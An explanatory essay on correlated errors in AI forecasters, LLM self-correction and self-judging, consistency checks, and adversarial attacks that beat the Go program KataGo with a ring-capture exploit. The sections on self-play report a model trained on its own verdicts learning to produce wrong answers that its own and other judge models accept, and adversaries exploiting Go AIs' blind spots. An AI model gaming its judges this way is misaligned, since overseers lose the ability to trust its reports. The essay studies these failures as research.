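In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models come from three different companies, and newer models have since overtaken them. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The paper estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the standard formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Models that grade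 other models' answers also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that six leading models used this way are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

### Fifteen votes on Colombian law

Voting can fail to help for reasons besides shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because models fail together.

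But the voters' scores also varied widely, from 0.577 to 0.905. The vote scored almost ten points above their average of 0.746 and beat 11 of the 15 models. It lost to the best model, Gemini, partly because it gave the weakest model's answers the same weight as the strongest's. Selection by losses would fix the equal weighting by moving money towards Gemini, but the regret bound guarantees only a result nearly as good as Gemini's own.

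At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the group "knows" the answer and voting fails to recover it. To use a group's knowledge, you need a way to tell which member has it on a given question, and counting the questions that somebody got right doesn't provide one.

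### When everyone is wrong at once

For questions with one right answer, a vote certainly fails when every voter is wrong, and correlations between pairs can't tell you how often that happens. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. Consider two ways this could come about:

- On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong. On each of the other three quarters, exactly one model is wrong, and it is a different one each time.
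- On a quarter of the questions all three are right. On each of the other three quarters, exactly two are wrong, and it is a different pair each time.

In both cases, each model is wrong on 50% of the questions and each pair is wrong together on 25%, the rate expected if their errors were independent. But all three models are wrong together on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

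Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no scheme that picks among their answers could score above 94.8% on that set. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

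Whether a developer can reduce joint failure depends on where the errors come from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a developer who has one set of training data and wants several models that don't all fail on the same case. Some errors come from random choices made during training, such as the network's starting weights. If most random starts would lead to the right answer on a question, training more models with fresh random starts makes it much less likely that they all fail. If each one fails independently 20% of the time, five will all fail only about 0.03% of the time.

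Other errors come from the data, and retraining on the same data doesn't fix them. Suppose one harvest record in a hundred comes from a wet spring. A sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no wet springs, and every model trained on that sample will have the same gap. It takes 459 records to get that chance below 1%, and 688 to get it below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, each tenfold cut in the chance of joint failure requires a further fixed amount of data, however many models the developer trains.

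Copies of a released model are less able to check each other than the models in this analysis, because the copies share both the training data and the random choices made in training. They differ only in the randomness of word sampling, so an error that another training run would have avoided is present in every copy.

### Shared luck

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when neither has made a mistake, because chance affects both forecasts in the same way. Suppose two perfect forecasters have the same information and both say 70% for a long list of events that each have a 70% chance. Whenever an event happens, both forecasts are 0.3 too low, and whenever it doesn't, both are 0.7 too high. Their errors are identical every time, so the correlation is 1, yet nobody with the same information could improve on either forecaster.

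The formula still correctly counts two such forecasters as one, because the second adds nothing to the first. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studied experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. But a correlation of 1 does not show whether the forecasters are biased.

Luck can also make independent errors look correlated. Suppose each forecaster is wrong by 10 percentage points, up or down at random and independently of the others. These mistakes have a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. The luck of the outcome, which all the forecasters share, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The measured correlation is therefore 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95, and ten forecasters count as only 1.04 independent ones. But averaging the ten forecasts still removes 90% of the avoidable variance.

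This matters for Spiro's figure of 0.77, which comes from comparing probabilities with outcomes that were sometimes a matter of chance. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts give a rough limit on how much of that correlation chance could explain. The crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084, while the three models averaged 0.175. Given what the crowd knew, chance can account for no more than 0.084 of the models' score, which would produce a correlation between them of about 0.5 at most. The rest of the correlation probably comes from mistakes the models share, or from news that the crowd had read and the models hadn't.

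The law, mathematics and Fermi questions have fixed answers, so this kind of luck doesn't affect the results, but missing information can have the same effect. In the Colombian test, several of the questions that nearly all models missed depended on a document the researchers hadn't supplied, or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Any competent lawyer without those texts might have failed too. A lawyer who had them could have predicted that the models would struggle, so whether the errors were predictable again depends on what the observer knew.

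### Correlated is not the same as predictable

A system can also have errors that anyone could predict and no correlation at all. Suppose every copy of the wheat model overestimates each harvest by 10%, and each also makes its own small random errors. To calculate a correlation, you first subtract each forecaster's average error, so the 10% disappears from the calculation. What remains is random, the correlation is zero, and the formula counts a hundred copies as a hundred forecasters. Their average is still 10% too high. (The formula's variance leaves out this constant bias, which is why the derivation began by assuming that errors average zero.)

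At the other extreme, a system that already used everything its observers knew would give the same answer every time, so its copies' errors would be perfectly correlated. Random disagreement between copies is a small sign of inefficiency, because anyone who runs the model thirty times can see which way a single answer is probably off. In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's smaller tests, a single answer from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wasn't efficient relative to someone willing to ask thirty times. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, thirty copies had an error 21.7% smaller than one copy's.

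An observer can show that errors are predictable only by using information available beforehand to produce better answers. For example, in Spiro's data all three models overestimated the probability of Yes, by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Subtracting a forecaster's average error lowers its Brier score by at least the square of that error, so Gemini's score would fall from 0.182 to about 0.162. An observer would have to estimate the average error from earlier questions and hope that it lasted, but wouldn't need to know anything about the events themselves.

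The Fermi experiment shows how easily an observer can overrate this ability. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around a million. An observer can't correct this bias simply by stretching the estimates away from the middle, because they see only the estimate and don't know whether the true quantity is large or small. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the best straight-line correction on some questions and tested it on others, it pulled the estimates further towards the middle. It reduced a single copy's error by 2.7% for the median model and 11.8% for the one that gained most, mainly by removing a general tendency to guess too high or too low. Most of the copies' shared error remained, and an observer who saw only the estimates had no way to predict it.

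## Whether a system can find its own errors

Copies of a model can't outvote an error they all share, but a system might still find the error by examining its own work. A comment under Arbital's definition of efficiency argues that a superintelligence must succeed at this. The argument has two premises:

1. An AI is never knowingly biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. Predicting the errors left in its own estimates is a task like any other, so a superintelligence does it better than humans by definition.

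Now suppose a human could predict one of those errors. By the second premise, the superintelligence could predict it too, and by the first, it would already have corrected it. So humans can't predict any of its errors. (The comment actually ends by saying that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", presumably a slip for "inefficient".)

### Better on average isn't enough

The second premise treats "better at predicting errors" as if it meant "predicts every error that a human predicts". Say a system has 100 predictable errors and finds 95% of them, while an expert finds only 20. The system is much better at the task, but if its misses fall at random, it will miss one of the expert's 20 on average and has only a 36% chance of missing none. If a group of experts can together find all 100, that chance falls below 1%.

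The argument works if "better" means that the system finds everything any human finds, and more. But a doubter would question exactly that, so the premise then assumes most of the conclusion.

The first premise also covers only the part of a bias that the system knows about. If its harvest forecasts are 10% too high and it believes they are 4% too high, its corrected forecasts will still be almost 6% too high. An agronomist who knows the true bias is 10% can predict the remaining error.

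### The same mistake in two places

A system may also be able to correct an error and still leave it in place. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models that lacked special training in reasoning. The test placed each mistake once in the user's message and once in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue.

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of its accuracy after its own mistake to its accuracy after a user's mistake. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but only 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. They had the knowledge to correct their mistakes, since they fixed the same mistakes when these appeared to come from someone else.

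Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which seldom showed a writer noticing and fixing an error. Training on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced it by 76%. But Tsui had chosen the mistakes for these tests. When the models saw mistakes they had made naturally, presented as somebody else's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them, possibly because they didn't know enough to catch the others.

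A model's explanation of its own mistake may not help with the next one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, reports that a model's explanation of an error can fail to match the model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

### Reasoning models check their work

Models trained to reason at length before answering check themselves far more often. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% from two older model families.

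These models can also recover from errors without mentioning them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into the models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems. Models in DeepSeek's R1 family reached the right final answer 55% to 78% of the time while leaving the inserted error in place.

Most corrections follow a visible sign of trouble, though. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 576 of Qwen3-8B's successful corrections followed an explicit problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and another 179 came without one. An error that produces no explicit problem won't trigger the more common kind of correction. For example, a wheat forecast can be 10% too high without containing a contradiction.

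Having the same model check its answers separately helps less than you might expect. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit by supposing that a model keeps answering until a checker accepts, then comparing the accuracy of the accepted answers with the model's usual accuracy. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time, with a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker would accept 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, raising accuracy to 54/78, or 69%. If the checker accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, accuracy would rise to 82%.

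Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a different family of models. This may be partly because a reasoning model has already checked its answer once, leaving fewer errors for a second check to find. But Lu and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Similarly, *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research-level proofs, reports that a model verifying its own proofs often missed subtle flaws, even when it wrote and verified them in separate calls.

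As models improve, they may find their remaining errors harder to detect. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which would make sense if they had already stopped making the easy ones. The weaker models included GPT-3.5, which is very old, so the ratio may not hold for current systems.

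*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that existing self-correction methods can break more answers than they fix. But a model fixed more than it broke, without outside help, when it wrote its reasoning as separate steps, looked for the first bad step and restarted from there.

Training can improve self-checking much more. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They then based about a quarter of its training reward on how accurately it assessed its own proofs. With a large search, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proof. Its training relied on ground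 truth, because mathematicians had graded the proofs and critiques that first trained the verifier.

The search also took a lot of computation. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times (4,096 checks in all), and then ran up to 16 rounds of revision. Nobody would run a search like this for every question put to a wheat forecaster, so small errors can survive for the same reason as the five-cent error in the contract's price.

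### Training on your own verdicts

If a model's checks miss some errors, training on those checks can make matters worse. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a kind of *self-play*, which means training in which a system's only opponent or judge is itself or a recent copy. (Developers have also used self-play to train Go programs, which turned out to have blind spots of their own.)

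The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then judged them without an answer key. Preference training pushed it towards answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou then checked the results against an answer key.

After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 test problems, but accuracy stayed near 0.20. The model had become better at writing wrong answers that the judge would accept. These answers were shorter than before and tidily structured, but their arithmetic was faulty. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflated acceptance rate.

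Other models, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Training a model to win the approval of a panel of three judges didn't stop the panel from accepting wrong answers. The model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and in one run the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Across three runs, that share averaged 65% after training.

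### Why accurate models showed a smaller gap

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, so it exceeds the accuracy by:

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

The gap can't be more than 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can't wrongly accept a correct answer. With an accuracy of 0.20, the limit is 0.80, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy before self-play was 0.84, so the limit was 0.16, and the measured gap was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy started at 0.89, self-play produced no inflation.

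Much of this improvement comes from the model being more accurate, which leaves the judge fewer wrong answers to accept. The gap would therefore shrink even if the judge were no better at spotting them. In the runs with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play. That figure matters more for efficiency than the gap does, because it measures how often the system misses the errors it still makes.

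### Answering before judging

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept only a match, that share fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could always see the answer it was checking. This test used 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

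A judge that solves problems independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of wrong acceptances can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 0.07. The first judge accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the answers it saw must have influenced its supposedly independent solutions.

In another experiment, Zhou hid the answers from the judge completely and used its verdicts as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so self-play no longer inflated its verdicts, but accuracy didn't improve.

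These results are striking, but the setup favored the remedy. Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy near 20%, while the judge solved the same problems 93% of the time when it worked them out itself. In later runs with Gemma, the judge that solved problems also had eight times as much room to write out its reasoning as the judge that only scored answers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from answering first.

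Answering a problem first doesn't help a judge that can't solve it. Zhou had Qwen3 models pick the best of 16 programs, then measured the gap between how often the judge approved its pick and how often the pick passed its tests. Answering first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The models that gave similar wrong answers to a Fermi question thirty times would have the same problem, because each new attempt would tend to repeat the error it was supposed to catch.

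The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier system. With Gemma as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. The remedy also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, as in a mathematics problem, so it can't be used on a business plan.

### Betting a system's answers against each other

An outsider can find some of a system's errors without knowing the right answers, by asking it related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI that puts the chance of winning an election at 60% for each of two rival parties. A trader could sell it a contract on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents.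 We can call it *self-arbitrage* when a system looks for such bets against its own answers and adjusts the answers until no such bet is left.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is *coherent*, meaning it obeys the laws of probability.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) report a less obvious case in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked a model three separate questions about a stock's return the next day, measured against its usual daily variation. The model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance of a small move in either direction. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 78.33%.

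A trader can buy the first two contracts for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. If the move is small, one of the purchased contracts pays $1, which covers the $1 the trader owes on the third. If the move is large, none of the contracts pays. The trader keeps 3.34 cents either way.

Andrews and Sarkar put 14 such questions about each stock to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average sure profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20% for the least coherent. Irrelevant remarks, even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

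When GPT-OSS-120B was asked all 14 questions together, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This is a problem for the first premise, because the model could evidently correct the error but didn't do so when the questions came in separate sessions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that most of the models it covers correctly handled outcomes that exclude or imply one another.

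### Mistakes a chess novice can see

Superhuman ability doesn't remove such inconsistencies. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so the rating shouldn't change either. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

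In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that allowed checkmate. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at zero. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but didn't eliminate them.

These failures count against efficiency even though a novice can't say what the right rating is. If a program is efficient relative to you, your best estimate after seeing its rating equals that rating. Two different ratings of the same position can't both equal your best estimate, so at least one is off in a direction you can predict, though you may not know which rating to distrust.

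### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The wheat model's steady 10% overestimates could also pass these checks.

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure, and Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models. But this may be only because more capable models are better at both consistency and accuracy.

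A more direct test is to make one forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove any sure profit from betting against them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that one prompt brought GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite closer to adding up to 100% but made its forecasts less consistent when they reworded a question.

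*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two forecasts about an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The smallest adjustment that fixes this sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it less accurate.

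The adjustment guarantees that the sum of the two squared errors falls by at least 0.005, whatever the result of the election. For instance, if the candidate loses, the sum falls from 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 to 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405. But the guaranteed improvement is small, and it applies only to the sum, so the one forecast you care about may get worse.

Yuan and colleagues tried to do better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and then revise the forecasts. They rewarded the model for consistency and for accuracy on events that had already resolved. The revisions lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

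Other tests by Yuan and colleagues suggest that something other than consistency made the forecasts more accurate. Without the reward for consistency, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the main result. Without access to the reasoning, it improved by only 2.7%. When they told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts agree, the forecasts became perfectly consistent, but their Brier score got 4% worse.

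Learning from outcomes can make a model's forecasts more consistent with each other. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning on the results of past forecasts reduced the sure profits traders could make from the model's forecasts, although nobody had trained it for consistency.

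## What self-play left uncorrected in game-playing systems

A program that learns a board game by self-play avoids the main difficulty with models that judge their own answers, because the rules decide who won each game. The best of these programs play far better than any human. Even so, the strongest open-source Go program kept making a mistake that amateurs can see, and years of repairs haven't clearly got rid of it.

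### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. If the opponent fills all the liberties, the group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The program is KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead from the promising moves. Search is measured in *visits*, and more visits usually mean better play.

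KataGo trains its network on games in which it plays both sides and chooses each move by search. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual result. The improved network then plays the next games.

Self-play works like a market with one trader. Search finds some of the network's errors, and training corrects them, but both sides use the same network and so share its remaining errors. Suppose KataGo's network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. The copy on the other side makes the same mistake, so it attacks the group in only one game in a hundred. In the other 99 games the group survives and its owner wins. Training then pushes the estimate towards a 99% chance of winning, even if a good opponent would capture the group every time, because the results come only from games KataGo plays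 against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, which in a game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee, so they tried to exploit KataGo.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary could only make legal moves, but its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and played early, weak versions of KataGo before the strong ones. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

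The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. A game ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules it had been trained to use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

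Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It also beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far above the roughly 128 at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

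The adversary beats KataGo but loses easily to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A better all-round player than KataGo would have beaten the amateurs too, so the adversary was exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

### The ring

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a *cyclic group*, a chain of stones that connects back to itself in a ring. Some of the adversary's stones are inside the ring, and others gradually surround it from outside. Eventually the ring runs out of liberties and the adversary captures all of it, which decides the game.

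KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won about 3% of these games, so anyone who recognized the plan could have made the forecast much more accurate by replacing 99% with 3%.

A human can also carry out the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server, and also won after giving it nine free stones. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

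Some other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it shouldn't win any games against superhuman opponents.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, lightvector, began starting a few self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings of stones. These were 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector reported that an early retrained network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. The network would need further rounds of training before the improvement spread back to earlier moves, when a player still has time to save the ring.

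In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested networks that had been through much more of this training. The original adversary's win rate against them had fallen to 0%. When the researchers retrained the adversary against the defended network, its win rate went back up to 92%. Its new strategy differed only slightly from the old one, and the retraining used 8% as much computing as the defence.

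The "gift" attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. An adversary using this attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest ordinary self-play, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. This made attacks harder but did not stop them. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, but at 65,536 visits it still lost 42% of games to the last one. A separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but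 only 4% at 4,096.

The third attempt changed the type of network. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for safe groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

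| Program | Games lost to a newly trained adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer trained by self-play | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player. A mixture of the two network types may do better. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that one such mixture significantly reduced the original adversary's success rate, which had been 70.44%, but Tseng and colleagues say it is still vulnerable to some ring positions.

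Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. Playing only one opponent, identical in strength and reasoning, may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck with a way of judging groups that fails on rings. A market has the same problem when every trader shares an error.

But the nine rounds suggest that a different opponent isn't enough. KataGo faced outsiders in those rounds and learned to beat each one without learning that rings in general are dangerous. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another. So the network seems to have rarely encountered this danger in self-play, and to have generalized too little from the examples it did get.

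Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find KataGo's errors took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist the attacks. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, so they recommend looking for ways to find attacks with less computing and to help the program learn more from each one. They also suggest letting the defended program update while somebody is trying to exploit it, which would make it more like a market price that moves as people trade.

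### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has kept improving. Its public training run, which began in November 2020, had produced about 95 million games by mid-2026, according to KataGo's training site, and volunteers had contributed strong new networks in March and April. On July 29, KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformer models, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. The main self-play run is due to switch to transformers.

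Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the switch alone to remove the weakness. However, the newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a similar attack on the 2026 networks, so it is unknown how vulnerable those networks are.

In ordinary play, even the best human now needs a head start. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin, the world's top-ranked player, received two free stones and extra time against KataGo in July 2026 because humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) reports that Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

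According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. The free stones gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points at the start, and Shin won by 11.5, so KataGo won back about seven points. Shin had planned to avoid fights and hold safe territory, and may have given up some of those points deliberately. The win was an achievement, since KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. But it doesn't show that Shin could find better moves than KataGo's, let alone predict its mistakes.

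### Predicting an error and discovering one

KataGo arguably isn't efficient, because a person who knows the plan can beat it the same way again and again. The case for calling it efficient is that finding the plan took a specially trained program, and people still can't improve on KataGo's moves in ordinary games.

The disagreement is partly about how an observer learns of an error. You can *predict* an error by thinking, as when you see that a forecaster has ignored the barometer. You can also *discover* one by trying things until something works, with no idea beforehand what that will be.

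Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by trial. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019 as a playing partner and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. The adversary needed about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, or more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor.

Playing a large number of games can expose very rare errors. Suppose random experiments turn up a certain mistake once in 10,000 games. Someone who plays 500 games has about a 5% chance of finding it, while a program that plays a million games will find it about 100 times. Because the opponent doesn't learn between games, the program can then practise exploiting the mistake until it can do so reliably.

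Traders can't replay the same day in the stock market a million times, and a trade that works tends to move the price against the next person who tries it. The test that KataGo failed was therefore much harsher than any a market has to pass, and a frozen copy of the stock market might well have failed it too.

Still, under Arbital's definition of efficiency, a predictable error counts against a system however people became able to predict it. Before 2022, KataGo may have been close to efficient relative to people who had only thought about its play. After the discovery, the same frozen network was not efficient relative to anyone who had studied the plan. One post in the forum thread with the developer's comments mentions an amateur ranked 5 kyu, far below professional level, who also reported exploiting the weakness.

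KataGo also differs from a market in what happens after someone finds a mistake. Trading on a known mistake helps to remove it from a market. As with the wheat forecaster, beating KataGo changed nothing unless the developer added the positions to its training. KataGo's networks were still losing to variations of the ring attack in May 2024, about a year and a half after the developer had started training against it.

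Calling this a discovery by trial also leaves out how easy the mistake is to see. It was hard to find out that KataGo would play into these positions, but once a ring is on the board and running out of liberties, an amateur can see the danger. Under the presumption of efficiency, an amateur in 2021 who saw such a ring while KataGo put its own chance of winning at 99% would have had to doubt their own analysis, even though it was correct.

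A user could sensibly keep the presumption for ordinary positions and drop it for rings. That would work for someone reviewing their own games, but it wouldn't protect KataGo from an opponent who can choose positions that make its rare error happen in almost every game. By contrast, a rare error in a wheat forecast stays rare because the agronomist who uses the forecast doesn't control the weather.

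### Two months on a public ladder

Generals.io, an online strategy game, offers a more favourable case for self-play. Each player builds an army on a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base, but can see only the squares near their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent always played against its current self and learned only from wins and losses, without copying human games.

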